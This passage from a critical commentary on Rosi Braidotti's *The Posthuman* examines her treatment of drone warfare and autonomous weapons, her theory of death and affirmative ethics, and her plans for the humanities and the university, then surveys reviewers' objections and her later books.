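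Braidotti stays close to the magazine's wording, but she says only that a kit makes lorries "remotely controlled" (p. 124). Law in Action's *Military Robots and Automated Killing*, which appears to reprint the survey, describes the kit as turning them into "remotely controlled or autonomous machines". Somebody near Las Vegas was operating the drone over Sirte, whereas an Israeli gun station called Samson could, she reports, work without human intervention (p. 126). She treats both as posthuman warfare because so much technology separates the killer from the killed. But the difference matters to an investigator, because only the drone has an operator who can be asked why he fired.

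She reports the arguments about such weapons without really choosing between them. Drone pilots told The Guardian that lawyers and intelligence analysts watch them closely, and that killing by remote control demands rigour. The Economist suggested that robot soldiers would not commit rape or burn down houses in anger. Critics, including former president Jimmy Carter, said that drone strikes are executions without trial, violate other countries' sovereignty and fuel extremism. Braidotti marvels at the machines and worries about "inhuman risks" (p. 127). She is more directly critical of the universities that helped develop them.

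She also says that engineers, philosophers and activists formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in Berlin in 2012 (p. 126), but the committee began earlier, in Sheffield. There, in September 2009, Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Mission Statement* discussing a ban on armed autonomous systems because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The committee held a workshop in Berlin in 2010, which may explain the mistake.

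The Economist's survey quoted Jürgen Altmann, one of ICRAC's founders, who predicted growing pressure on armies to automate their robots, if only so that the machines could shoot before being shot (ICRAC, 2012). Braidotti leaves this out, although it helps to explain why armies might resist a ban. On 21 November 2026, countries at UN-backed talks in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

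### Why death is "behind us"

After discussing robots, Braidotti sets out a theory of death (pp. 130–142). She says that what people think about death depends on what they assume about life. She thinks that individuals only occupy life for a while, as they might a time-share (p. 133), and that zoe carries on without them. Death is therefore not simply the end of life, as it would be if life belonged to individuals.

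Following Deleuze, Braidotti distinguishes personal from impersonal death (p. 131). Personal death is the end of the "I". Impersonal death is harder to define, but it seems to be the transience built into every living thing, which she regards as part of the process by which life keeps changing form.

Braidotti writes that death is "behind us" (p. 133), meaning that although our bodies have yet to die, we already know that they will, and this awareness has shaped us ever since it arrived, including our sense of time and our relations with others. She recommends making friends with this fact and living as "a transient, slightly wounded visitor" (p. 132).

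This may be good advice, but it conflates death with the knowledge of death, and only the knowledge is behind us. Most people fear what is still to come, the loss of everyone and everything they care about. Braidotti partly concedes this with a joke about having to give up "that which is the nearest and dearest to me, namely myself" (p. 121). She attributes the difficulty to narcissism and thinks we can learn from imagining a world without ourselves.

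She then makes a bolder claim, that people's deepest wish is to disappear in their own way (pp. 135–136). She describes the ethical life as "virtual suicide", meaning that people should give their lives a style that prepares for the end and should break out of dull repetition, not that they should kill themselves. She calls the final merging of the self with its surroundings "becoming-imperceptible". She cites the psychoanalyst Adam Phillips for part of this. The claim is surprising because she distrusts universal claims about human beings, and she gives little reason to think that everybody has such a wish.

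### What can affirmation do for the victims?

People killed in a drone strike cannot die in their own style, because they have neither time nor choice. Braidotti has just described such people, so it is fair to ask what her theory offers them.

Braidotti answers that affirmation "does not deny the reality of horrors, violence and destruction" (p. 122) but deals with them differently. Affirmative ethics means turning pain and loss into new relations and shared action (pp. 129–130). It depends on her view of death. In her account, life is never only one person's, so others can take up what a victim has lost. Everyone also already lives with the wound of mortality, so being wounded doesn't have to end a person's ability to act or form ties.

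Braidotti calls the work of the Caribbean writer Édouard Glissant an illuminating example (pp. 132–133). The colonial powers had imposed their own languages and culture. Glissant started from the experience of slavery and called for languages and cultures to mix throughout the world. The example makes her idea much clearer. It shows that survivors and descendants can make something new out of a catastrophe, usually over generations, though Braidotti never suggests that the dead can.

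Braidotti draws on the legal theorist Patrick Hanafin, who would like a politics that is not based on injury. In her account of his view, the law recognizes people as full citizens only as victims, through injury and reparation (p. 129). But a family whose house has been bombed may want that recognition first, along with compensation and the name of whoever gave the order. Braidotti protests that the civilians whom armies call "collateral damage" have a status closer to that of terrified zoo animals in Sarajevo than to casualties under the Geneva Convention (p. 142). That protest makes sense only if the Convention's protection is worth having. Affirmative ethics makes most sense as an addition to legal rights, though she doesn't put it that way.

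It also needs a way to tell good transformations from bad ones. In the book's conclusion she gives criteria: actions should be collective and not for profit, accept people's dependence on others, experiment with new possibilities, and link theory to practice (p. 191). A volunteer militia might meet all of them. She could exclude it by appealing to her further idea that ethics should increase people's power to form relations with others (p. 194), because killing destroys that power.

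### A charge she partly accepts

Universities helped to build the robots, but Braidotti opens her case in chapter 4 (pp. 143–185) with a complaint about the humanities. The cognitive scientist in her fourth vignette accused them of "intrinsic anthropocentrism" and "methodological nationalism" (p. 10), meaning that they study only human beings and divide their research along national lines. He thought this made them unfit for public funding.

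Braidotti writes, "This criticism hurts" (p. 152), and she accepts much of it. She finds her field insular and unthinkingly centred on Europe and on humans. She also agrees that humanities scholars should explain better how they arrive at their knowledge (p. 153).

Braidotti does not accept that the humanities are finished. Scholars have been founding new areas of study for decades, from gender studies to research on animals and disability, which she sees as a sign of vitality (p. 155). Humanities research also draws on lived experience and, in Europe, on many languages, so she doubts that it should have to follow the methods of the natural sciences (pp. 156–157). She also notes that in debates on climate change, others assign the humanities the "human" questions and then blame them for being interested only in humans (p. 172).

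### New fields and rules of method

Braidotti wants the humanities to stop treating "Man" as their proper object of study. Her most developed example of how they could do this is the environmental humanities (pp. 159–161), where a historian might follow Chakrabarty and combine geology with social history. She also recommends the digital humanities, where scholars can compare the effects of computers on knowledge with those of the printing press. Later she adds cognitive, bio-genetic and global humanities (p. 184) but barely describes them.

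Braidotti's clearest example of cooperation across species lines is the One Health Initiative (pp. 161–162), which brings together doctors, vets and environmental scientists because humans and animals share many diseases and catch some from one another. The programme is sensible, but the professions she names are all medical or scientific. She doesn't say what a philosopher or literary critic would contribute, though a chapter on the humanities needs to explain this.

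She is more specific about method. Her six "golden rules" (pp. 163–169) are roughly these:

| Rule | What it asks of a scholar |
|---|---|
| Cartographic accuracy | Work out how your place, period and share of power affect what you claim to know |
| Trans-disciplinarity | Combine fields closely enough to disturb the habits of each |
| Critique with creative figurations | Along with criticism, offer new images of the subject, such as the cyborg or the nomad |
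| Non-linearity | Follow a text's connections and effects, without treating the author's intention as its truth |
| Memory and imagination | Treat remembering as a way of reworking the past |
| De-familiarization | Give up habits of thought that put humans, or your own group, at the centre |

Her treatment of Gaddafi's death shows what the first rule can achieve, because connecting Sirte with Sicily and Las Vegas brings in people whom most coverage ignored. But such a map also needs to get basic facts right, and hers has the wrong dates and strike count.

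The rule of non-linearity is riskier. Braidotti says a reader owes loyalty to the "intensity of the affective forces" in a text (p. 167), meaning its power to move and change people. The same page may move two readers in opposite ways. Braidotti promises a different form of accuracy (p. 165) but doesn't say how either reader could find out they were wrong.

### The university she wants

Braidotti borrows the word "multi-versity" from Clark Kerr, then head of the University of California, who coined it in 1963 for institutions with a growing number of social and economic tasks (p. 178). She is critical of the present version, in which administrators have replaced professors as the central figures, "excellence" has no definite content, and junior staff may work in call-centre conditions (pp. 174, 182–183).

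Her own multi-versity would be more closely tied to its city. She draws on a study of universities in Chinese cities and imagines the whole city as a science park, with public access to scientific and administrative data (pp. 179–180). Teachers would combine technical skills with civic responsibility, and education would be valued for its own sake as well as for preparing students for jobs. New research areas would cover knowledge in a technological society, relations between the arts and sciences, and the many languages of a global world (p. 183). She wants a university that resembles the society it serves, and happily admits to some "residual Humanism" in wanting this.

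In practice, students would take more courses shared with the sciences and learn to ask who produced a piece of knowledge and for whom. Researchers would work in mixed teams on problems such as climate change. But she doesn't propose a syllabus, a way of appointing staff across departments or a source of money. The lack of a funding source is the most awkward gap, because she quotes Louis Menand's warning that lack of money is the surest killer of academic freedom (p. 182). She wants knowledge production to be non-profit (p. 185), yet expects the same university to meet the demands of the labour market and the corporate world (p. 180).

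Braidotti points out that leading universities help to develop "killing robots" (p. 127), but she never says whether the university she proposes would refuse to do so. Closer ties with industry could easily bring in more military research.

### "The best of all possible posthuman worlds"

Braidotti partly restates her argument in the conclusion (pp. 186–197), but she now says that "joint projects and activities" (p. 190) could hold her "affirmative bond" together. These projects should also leave later generations a world worth living in. She calls hope "a way of dreaming up possible futures" (p. 192) and thinks it grows out of everyday practices.

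Braidotti was finishing the book during the 2012 London Olympics, and she ends it with two runners. Usain Bolt had just won the 100 metres in 9.63 seconds, and Oscar Pistorius, running on carbon-fibre legs, had become the first double amputee to compete in Olympic running. She wants citizens to discuss and decide together what limits such altered bodies should have, without assuming that humanist principles come first (p. 196). This is one of her few concrete political proposals. Officials deciding whether Pistorius may race would still need an idea of fairness, and she doesn't supply a posthuman one.

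In the book's last sentence, Braidotti calls the present "quite simply the best of all possible posthuman worlds" (p. 197), because people have made it by their joint efforts and imagination. But people also made the drones and the detention camps by joint effort. She may be joking, since the phrase comes from Leibniz and Voltaire mocked it in *Candide*. If she means it literally, it is hard to reconcile with her own advice to be worthy of the times while resisting their violence and injustice (p. 178).

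## How did reviewers judge the book?

Most reviewers liked the direction of *The Posthuman* better than its arguments. They welcomed Braidotti's energy and her wish to build something after decades of criticism, but complained that she had not explained her central ideas or shown how anyone could act on them. The book reached readers well outside her field. Roden (2013) reviewed it in *Braidotti's Vital Posthumanism* for the transhumanist *Humanity+ Magazine*, and *New Scientist* also reviewed it. According to Braidotti (2020), the *New Scientist* review argued that the posthuman is too important to be left to academics.

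### A bold theory without definitions

In *Rosi Braidotti, The Posthuman*, a review for the journal Argument, the Polish philosopher Magdalena Hoły-Łuczaj (2014) finds the style lively and free of the mannerisms common in continental philosophy. She also thinks Braidotti was brave to try to base ethics on claims about what exists, after postmodern thinkers had made this difficult.

Braidotti's vital materialism, which was supposed to do this, disappointed the reviewer most. She says that Braidotti never properly explains what matter is, leaves the "potentia of life" (p. 137) undefined, and describes life itself in vague and lofty terms (p. 190). She also found the book repetitive, and explains that her chapter summaries get shorter because the later chapters repeat earlier material.

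She adds that Braidotti misreads deep ecology (p. 84) by overlooking how much her own position shares with it, namely a strong belief in equality and a debt to Spinoza. A proper comparison would have shown what was new in Braidotti's position. Braidotti and deep ecology differ over the self, but readers have to work out much of this for themselves.

Hoły-Łuczaj also takes page 190 to mean that posthumanism extends the rights of humanism to non-human beings. Braidotti rejects this idea in her second chapter as "compensatory humanism". She is probably partly to blame if a trained philosopher can finish the book with that impression.

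Michael Cronin of Dublin City University criticises the prose in *The Last Post* (Dublin Review of Books, 2014). He quotes Braidotti's sentence "I am a she-wolf, a breeder that multiplies cells in all directions" and says that it makes the heart sink. In her Yale lectures, Braidotti asks listeners to treat her vocabulary as "a set of formulae" rather than dismiss it as jargon (p. 30). The comparison doesn't help her much, because people who use formulae normally say what the symbols stand for, and Hoły-Łuczaj was asking her to do the same for her terms.

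### Can self-organizing matter support an ethics of equality?

Braidotti bases her "zoe-centred egalitarianism" on the claim that living matter organizes itself. The Italian media theorist Tiziana Terranova, who is sympathetic to this kind of materialism, calls the book "courageous and ambitious" in *The (European) Posthuman Predicament* (2014). She has doubts about the passage where Braidotti says that modern science has reinforced and updated Spinoza's idea that matter is one (p. 57). She asks whether treating a philosophical theory as something scientists have confirmed leaves the humanities subordinate to the natural sciences.

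Terranova also asks whether all the new humanities need the same theory of matter. Scholars in these fields already use phenomenology, historical materialism and several other approaches, and she thinks every science needs some distrust of foundations.

In *Anthropos Redux*, Braidotti defends monism against people who dismiss it too quickly. She says Spinoza's monism allowed French philosophers after 1968 "to define matter as vital and self-organising". On this account, they reached their view by rereading Spinoza and Marx. Biology may fit that view, but it wasn't their reason for holding it, so the appeal to science on page 57 looks more like an illustration than a proof.

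Even if the science is right and every living thing organizes itself, it would not follow that all living things matter equally. An investor in biotechnology could agree with everything Braidotti says about matter and still patent a mouse. She comes close to admitting this on page 2, where she calls the self-organizing structure of living matter "an assumption" and says it remains to be seen whether it will lead to playful experiments with the body, moral panic or the profit-minded pursuit of genetic capital.

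Spinoza, whose monism Braidotti adopts, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to hers about animals. In the *Ethics*, he accepts that animals have feelings but says that people may use them as they please, because their nature differs from ours.

Braidotti could defend herself by making a weaker claim. Some humanists ranked people above everything else because they thought that only humans had minds and that the rest of nature was inert. If matter is not inert, they lose that reason, and facts can refute an argument for inequality without proving equality. But other reasons for ranking remain. Someone who ranks living things by their capacity to suffer will still put a hen above a lettuce, even though the lettuce organizes itself.

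It is also unclear which things Braidotti considers equal. Hoły-Łuczaj guesses that Braidotti means individual beings but notes that she never says so. If she does mean individuals, a patient and the bacteria in his lungs have equal claims, and a doctor who prescribes antibiotics is doing something terrible. If the value belongs to zoe as a whole, neither the doctor nor a poultry farmer does anything wrong, since life continues whatever happens to particular bacteria or hens. Braidotti wants people to answer for the well-being of particular engineered animals, so she needs a position between these two.

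In the Yale lectures, Braidotti now calls posthuman thought "neofoundationalist" (p. 26), so she clearly wants her account of matter to support the ethics. But she begins from desire instead of self-organization. Following Spinoza, she describes our essence as a desire to endure, and she values whatever increases our ability to form relations with others (pp. 23–25). This is a better starting point, because things can go well or badly for a creature that is trying to survive.

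She also says we have reason to care about others because hatred and the pleasure of humiliating people damage those who feel them as well as their victims. This is plausible for a bully, but less so for a prosperous farmer who bears his hens no ill will and cages them because it is cheap.

The lectures also extend the ethics to technology. *The Posthuman* left it unclear whether machines have zoe. In 2017 Braidotti says zoe must "embrace" an egalitarianism that includes technology, and that intelligence and thinking belong to "self-organizing technological networks" as well as living matter (p. 21). She uses "thinking" very broadly, to mean the power of any embodied subject to affect others and be affected by them (p. 22).

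Even so, if networks get equal standing because they organize themselves, the data-mining systems she criticizes in the same lecture (p. 12) would seem to qualify. Guattari's condition would help here, because a network that renews itself only together with the people who work on it would not qualify on its own.

### Does she need a subject?

The reviewers disagreed most sharply about Braidotti's decision to keep the concept of a subject. In *On posthuman subjectivity* (2015), the sociologist Annette-Carina van der Zaag considers this the best thing in the book. She agrees with Braidotti that scholars of science and technology have become so enthusiastic about relations between humans and things that they have almost stopped asking how power forms subjects. She adds that people "who never made it into full Humanity" do not easily give up the struggle for a position from which to speak.

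These reviewers do not include any of the scholars Braidotti criticizes for political neutrality, such as Nikolas Rose and Peter-Paul Verbeek. A reply from Rose would have been useful, because Braidotti herself credits him with an account of the subject, and van der Zaag makes the charge against the field in general without testing it against his work.

The sociologist Simon Susen is much less convinced. Writing about *The Posthuman* together with Braidotti's later work, he finds it far from clear why a thinker with her poststructuralist background should want to keep the concept of the subject. If the subject includes animals, seeds, cells and machines, he argues, the word ends up referring to "everything and nothing". He also worries that she gives every kind of being the same moral agency, because she says so little about language, self-awareness, reason and the other capacities that distinguish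 human beings.

Susen's second worry is only half right about *The Posthuman*, because Braidotti in practice asks only human beings to behave better. But this makes his request for an account of human capacities more pressing. If only some members of the shared subject can take responsibility for what it does, she should say which ones and what makes them capable of it. Instead, she says in the lectures that a subject's ethical core is "not their moral intentionality but their relational capacity" (p. 28). Seeds have relations too, so this makes it harder to see why people in particular should be responsible.

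Susen is less fair when he calls Braidotti's term "relational ethics" redundant, arguing that all ethics concerns relations. Kant wrote a lot about how people should treat one another, but unlike Braidotti, he didn't think that a person consists of relations. Susen's overall verdict is friendlier than his complaints suggest. He thinks Braidotti provides a powerful framework for discussing exclusion, engagement and empathy.

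### Europe and the word "we"

Terranova was struck by how strongly Braidotti emphasizes Europe as both the place where humanism began and the place that suffers most from its decline. She reads the book as addressed mainly to Europe, and especially to its universities and their shrinking humanities departments. She asks what difference an African, Indian or Japanese posthumanism would make, though she does not object to Braidotti writing from where she lives.

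This question is uncomfortable for Braidotti, who accuses Hegel and Husserl in her first chapter of treating Europe's history as the standard for everyone. She does use many writers from outside the European tradition, including Fanon, Césaire, Shiva, Mbembe and Glissant, but mostly to criticize European humanism or to describe violence. Glissant is the clearest exception. The book would look different if it had begun with a tradition in which Man was never the measure of all things, because it might have had less humanism to argue against.

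Susen makes a related objection to Braidotti's claim that "we" are becoming posthuman. He finds the "we" vague because she doesn't say who is included, and presumptuous because class, ethnicity, gender, age and ability affect how far people take part in such a change.

Braidotti had already asked herself a version of this question at Yale: "Whose crisis is it?" (p. 14). Her answer was a slogan, "We are in this together but we are not one and the same" (p. 26), and she added that people have to construct this togetherness. Her example was high-tech greenhouses where unregistered migrants pick most of the produce (p. 11). It shows why a single "we" doesn't fit both the people who buy the produce and those who pick it, but not what the two groups could build together. Susen thinks the slogan is merely rhetorical without more attention to such divisions.

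Braidotti has continued to write about Europe. Rosi Braidotti (2026) lists among her books *Post-Nationalism, the Unfinished Project of the European Union*, published the same year. A focus on Europe is reasonable in a book about the European Union but needs more justification in one about the condition of humanity.

### Deaths that drugs could prevent

Van der Zaag objects mainly to Braidotti's theory that death is already "behind us" (pp. 131–135). She calls the passage beautiful but thinks it favours the sublime over ordinary suffering. Her example is AIDS. People with HIV who take antiretroviral drugs do not have to die of it, yet many in sub-Saharan Africa would die because they could not get the drugs. Those deaths had not already happened, and a fairer distribution of medicine could have prevented them.

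The objection is hard to answer, and it is more damaging because Braidotti herself mentions access to HIV drugs (p. 117) when she discusses how institutions let some people die. She raises the relevant case in the first half of the chapter but overlooks it in the second. Van der Zaag finds the first half more useful. She uses Braidotti's link between managing life and managing death to examine drug companies that run trials in poor countries, where people take few other medicines and the effect of a new drug is easier to see. She asks how far these companies manage dying while claiming to save lives.

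In the Yale lectures, Braidotti says that working through pain keeps people who have been hurt from becoming resigned and passive (pp. 25–26). This is reasonable advice for the bereaved, but a patient who lacks medicine needs someone to supply it more than a new attitude to pain.

Braidotti also counts resentment among the negative passions that weaken people's ties to others, but this is doubtful in the case of AIDS activism. In the 1980s and 1990s, activists' fury with governments and drug companies helped to bring them together. She could call such anger affirmative because of what it achieved, but then people could judge it only afterwards, so the distinction would give little help to someone deciding whether to be angry.

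### From "ought" to "can"

Cronin found Braidotti's hopefulness welcome at a time when universities were demoralized. But he kept wondering "how to get from 'ought' to 'can'". He doubts her plans for the university and her criteria for a posthuman ethics, which require action to be collective and not for profit (p. 191). Without a different political economy or a group of people able to bring one about, he says, these amount to a pious prayer. He says she concentrates too much on the subject, describing the people she wants us to become and neglecting the means they would need. He was writing in Ireland a few months after its international bailout ended, and his example is the power of debt over people's lives.

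Braidotti could reply that any group, including Cronin's "collectivities", needs some idea of who it is before it can take control of anything. But this shows only that such an idea is necessary, and a better understanding of the self will not pay for her university. Susen takes the doubt further by pointing out that capitalism is good at absorbing its critics. Braidotti says that the new humanities can work with corporations and subvert them at the same time, which Susen thinks is far from obvious.

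In *Posthuman Digital Subject*, Sağlam brings a similar suspicion to law, arguing that the rules on personal data promote the interests of companies and turn human identity and personality rights into commodities. This matters for Braidotti because she calls information about individuals "the true capital today" (p. 61) but also wants to loosen the boundary around the individual. A woman who tells a company to delete her records relies on a fairly firm boundary between what is hers and what is not. Braidotti can reply that companies already ignore this boundary, but that could equally be a reason to defend it.

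### The later books and recent judgements

Braidotti's later books keep the main argument and add to it. In *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019), she again criticizes the masculine ideal of reason and the belief that humans are exceptional, the two targets that *What is Posthuman Epistemology?* (Theory, Culture & Society) identifies. The setting is now more urgent, and a profile by Harvard's Graduate School of Design describes her as concerned with surviving a fourth industrial revolution and a sixth mass extinction at once. She says that people on the margins and people in power must work together on solutions, though Cronin would presumably ask why the people in power should agree to this.

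According to Rodriguez-Muguruza (2022), in *Review of Rosi Braidotti's, Posthuman Feminism*, Braidotti argues in *Posthuman Feminism* (2022) that mainstream posthuman scholars have neglected feminist theory, which she regards as a forerunner of their work. The claim fits *The Posthuman*, where feminists provide much of the critique of Man. But Donna Haraway, her most important ally in that book, avoids the word "posthuman" for her own work and criticizes posthumanism as a philosophical movement.

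ArtReview's *Which Enlightenment Do You Prefer* gives the harshest verdict on the later work. It compares contemporary critical theory to a bad trip in which "everything is connected, but nothing means anything" and offers *Posthuman Feminism* as an example. Hoły-Łuczaj makes the same complaint more politely. The criticism is unfair to Braidotti's best cases, such as the drone over Sirte, where the connections she draws between distant places mean a good deal, but it is fairer to passages in which she says that everything is related without saying how.

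Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, still quotes Braidotti's motto "we are all in this together" to illustrate how critical posthumanists think. He associates it with "flat" ontologies, theories in which no kind of being ranks above another. This short version, which does sound flat, omits the words "not one and the same", with which Braidotti acknowledges the inequalities between people.

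Braidotti was still making her case in February 2026, in an interview in Melbourne for ABC radio's *Can 'planetary civics' save us from techno-catastrophe?* (2026). The programme introduced her view of technology and climate change as "positive without being blindly optimistic".
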